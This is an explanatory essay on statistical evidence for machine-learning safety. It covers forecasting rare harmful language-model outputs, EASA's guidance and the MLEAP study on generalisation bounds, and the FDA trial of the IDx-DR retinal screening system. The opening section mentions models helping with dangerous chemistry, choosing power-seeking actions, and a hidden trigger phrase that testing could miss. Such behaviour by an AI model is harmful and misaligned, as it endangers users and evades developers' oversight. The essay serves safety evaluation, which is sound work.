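A developer may test a language model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to people who send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from the test prompts how bad the worst answers will be after release. For each test prompt, they use the model's token probabilities to estimate the probability of a harmful answer. They can do this even when that probability is one in a billion, so they can learn from prompts whose harmful answers are too rare to find by sampling.

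They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. They convert each prompt's probability p to −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the largest converted value should rise by the same amount each time the number of prompts is multiplied by ten.

Suppose the highest probability among 100 prompts is e^−20, about 2 in a billion, and the highest among 1,000 is e^−10, about 1 in 22,000. A straight line on their scale means that the exponent halves again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the highest probability among 100,000 prompts should be about e^−2.5, or 8%. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing actions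 that gain power.

A forecast of this kind can be useful, but it isn't a bound, because it assumes that the pattern among the tested prompts continues among untested ones. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model behave badly, and the other prompts reveal nothing about it. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the phrase, so the forecast could be reassuring even though about ten in every ten million user prompts would trigger the behaviour. The rule of three, applied to 10,000 prompts with no bad answer, would allow up to 3,000 bad answers in ten million. That limit is very loose, but it requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

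### What EASA asks for

Aviation regulators have long handled the limits of testing ordinary software by requiring stricter development and checking when a failure would be more dangerous. Under the main standard, DO-178C, manufacturers don't have to prove a failure rate for the program. Neural networks don't fit this approach well, because nobody writes the weights or can trace each one to a requirement.

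EASA began working with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing camera systems for aircraft, to find alternatives. Their 2020 joint report described how generalisation bounds might form part of the evidence, using a system that finds the runway during landing as its example. A second report, in 2021, considered a system that detects other aircraft. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA concludes from the first report that bounds for large models are often too high unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

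The concept paper gives the form of the VC bound behind this judgement. Under that formula, reducing the margin to one percentage point requires about 124,000 training examples per unit of VC dimension, or about 124 billion for a class of networks with a VC dimension of one million.

The paper nevertheless includes bounds among its objectives for applicants seeking approval of a machine-learning system. Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Under Objective LM-14, the applicant should check those bounds on the test data. Neither objective sets a maximum error or specifies how tight the bound must be. Under another objective, applicants define acceptable levels of performance for their own use case.

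LM-04 does not commit applicants to training-based bounds, despite its wording. EASA writes that until sharper bounds become available, applicants can use the test phase to obtain bounds that don't depend on the model's complexity, although they will then need a large test set. The test set must share no examples with the training data, and for safety-related uses it should ideally come from real operations. EASA also warns that changing the model after a poor test result may make the test set unusable, in which case the applicant has to collect another.

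The concept paper is preliminary guidance and covers only systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. It excludes systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI and suggested ways of meeting them. EASA issued it for consultation, so it placed no duties on manufacturers. A joint working group of SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE has been drafting an industry process standard, ARP6983 or ED-324, which covers how developers plan, carry out and document their work.

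### Bounds tried on aviation systems

EASA also commissioned MLEAP, a two-year study of how applicants could meet objectives such as LM-04. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out, and the views in it are theirs. The executive summary of *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) describes the three uses they studied.

| Task | Target |
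|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | At most 10% of words wrong |
| Finding lightning damage and dents on aircraft | 95% accuracy |
| Avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft (ACAS Xu) | Reproduce an existing set of lookup tables completely |

A test set of ordinary size can certify the first two targets. The ACAS Xu tables have a finite number of entries, so a developer can run the network on every entry and count the errors, without needing a sampling margin. That check does not cover inputs between the entries, but mathematical proof sometimes can. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that prototype ACAS Xu networks satisfied certain safety properties throughout whole regions of inputs. Galibert and colleagues note that with current tools such proofs mostly cover limited regions and are difficult for larger networks.

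The full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), first tests the bounds on a simpler problem, classifying small pictures of clothing into ten types. The researchers used 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images to compare six networks with between 567,000 and 22 million weights. The loss was the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct type, so a network that gives all ten types equal probability has a loss of 2.3. The researchers wanted a limit of about 0.4 on the gap between training loss and true loss, and the measured gaps did not exceed it.

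The table shows the range of limits on the gap across the six networks, at 95% confidence.

| Basis of the bound | Calculated before training | Calculated after training |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 136 to 62,218 | 1.8 to 147 |
| PAC-Bayes, three versions | 4 to 6,438 | 1.2 to 67 |
| Compression | 3 to 21 | 3 to 21 |
| How well the training images cover the problem | Not calculated | 2.2 to 2.8 |
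| Uniform stability | 11 | 11 |
| Stability of gradient descent | 1.8 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Variability of the decision boundary | 10 | 10 |

None of the limits came near 0.4, and some rest on assumptions that the networks don't meet. The theorem behind the stability of gradient descent requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, but a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. The figure of 11 for uniform stability comes from an assumed stability of 0.2 rather than a measurement on the trained networks.

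The researchers then designed a smaller network, with 424,810 weights, to lower the limits. One PAC-Bayes limit fell from 14.4 to 0.8, and the limit from gradient descent fell from 1.6 to 0.54, but test accuracy also fell, from 91% to 89%. Adding the 0.8 to a training loss of about 0.2 gives a limit of 1.0 on the true loss, which the researchers translate into an average probability of 37% for the right answer.

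This limit is less informative than it looks. A network that gives the right type a probability of 37% and one wrong type 63% on every image has a loss of 1.0, yet all its answers are wrong. By contrast, 89% accuracy on the 10,000 test images gives an exact binomial limit of about 11.5% on the error rate, provided nobody used those images to design the network.

The study set aside a bound of this second kind for a reason that seems mistaken. Kawaguchi and his co-authors proved the bound, which uses held-out data and adds a penalty for the number of models that might be evaluated on that data. The study's researchers called this number enormous, since tiny changes to the weights produce new models, and concluded that the bound was vacuous. But the theorem lets the set of models depend on the training data, so a developer who has finished training one network needs to count only that one.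 With 10,000 held-out images, the formula then adds at most 1.2 percentage points to the measured error, or 2.3 if the developer is choosing among 1,000 finished networks. EASA's concept paper recommends this approach for the time being.

The researchers also calculate that a developer needs 265 million test examples to measure an error rate to within 0.01 percentage points at 99% confidence. That is correct for Hoeffding's inequality, but if the system makes no mistakes on the test examples, about 46,000 are enough to show at the same confidence that its error rate is below 0.01%.

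For the speech system, the bounds calculated before training were vacuous, which the researchers attribute to the very large number of weights. Galibert and colleagues conclude from the aviation tests that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were "inconclusive" for deep ones. On the clothing images, though, even the network with 424,810 weights was too large for a useful bound. After those experiments, the researchers working for EASA wrote that they relied on "a bundle of clues" about generalisation more than on tight statistical guarantees. The clues included learning curves, repeated training on different parts of the data, and tests with noisy inputs.

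The bounds did not help much with design either. Before training, they supported choosing the smallest fully connected network, which had five layers, but the researchers preferred one with eleven when they compared settings on validation data.

### A medical device that passed on a test set

Medical regulators have accepted neural networks on the basis of a test alone. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and indicates whether staff at an ordinary clinic should send the patient to an eye specialist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018 for use without a doctor interpreting the images.

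The decisive study was *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and obtained complete results for 819. An independent reading centre provided the correct diagnoses, using better images than the system had. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears.

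| Measure | Goal set before the trial | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The whole interval for specificity lies above the goal. Measured sensitivity is above its goal of 85%, but the interval extends below 85%, so the trial did not prove that the goal was exceeded. The interval is wide because sensitivity is measured only on people with the disease, and only 198 of the 819 had it. The system missed 25 of them, which gives an exact upper limit of about 17% on the miss rate at 95% confidence.

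The system could also return no result if the photographs were too poor. It gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whose eyes the reading centre could assess, so its sensitivity did not come from excluding most of the difficult cases.

The developers had fixed the software before the trial began, so nobody needed a bound on the size of the network. The participants came from the kind of clinic that would use the system, and the clinics' own staff took the photographs. The trial therefore tested the camera, the staff and the software together. If the developers had certified the network from its training images, they would still have had to show that photographs from a busy clinic were similar enough to those images.

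A few hundred patients were enough because the permitted error rate was high. A missed case is serious, but a later test may still catch it, whereas an aircraft collision can't be undone. Damage to the retina usually develops over years, and the system tells patients with a negative result to return for another test in twelve months. Many people with diabetes were also not getting regular eye examinations, so a system that missed one case in eight could still find disease that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

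If the FDA had required a miss rate below 1%, the trial would have needed 299 people with the disease and no misses. At the same prevalence, that means about 1,240 participants. A trial of that size is feasible, but this system would almost certainly have failed it. To show a miss rate below one in a billion, the trial would have needed more than 12 billion participants, which is more than the world's population.

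The FDA's rules for retinal diagnostic software require clinical performance data on sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency also asks manufacturers to keep test data independent of training data and to report results for relevant patient groups. Manufacturers bring many other AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, often with stored images instead of a new trial.

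Since then the FDA has also made it easier to update an approved model. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but each update needs its own evidence. If a manufacturer splits δ = 0.05 equally among ten updates, then to prove a miss rate below 1% it must test 528 people with the disease each time, instead of 299, and miss none of them.
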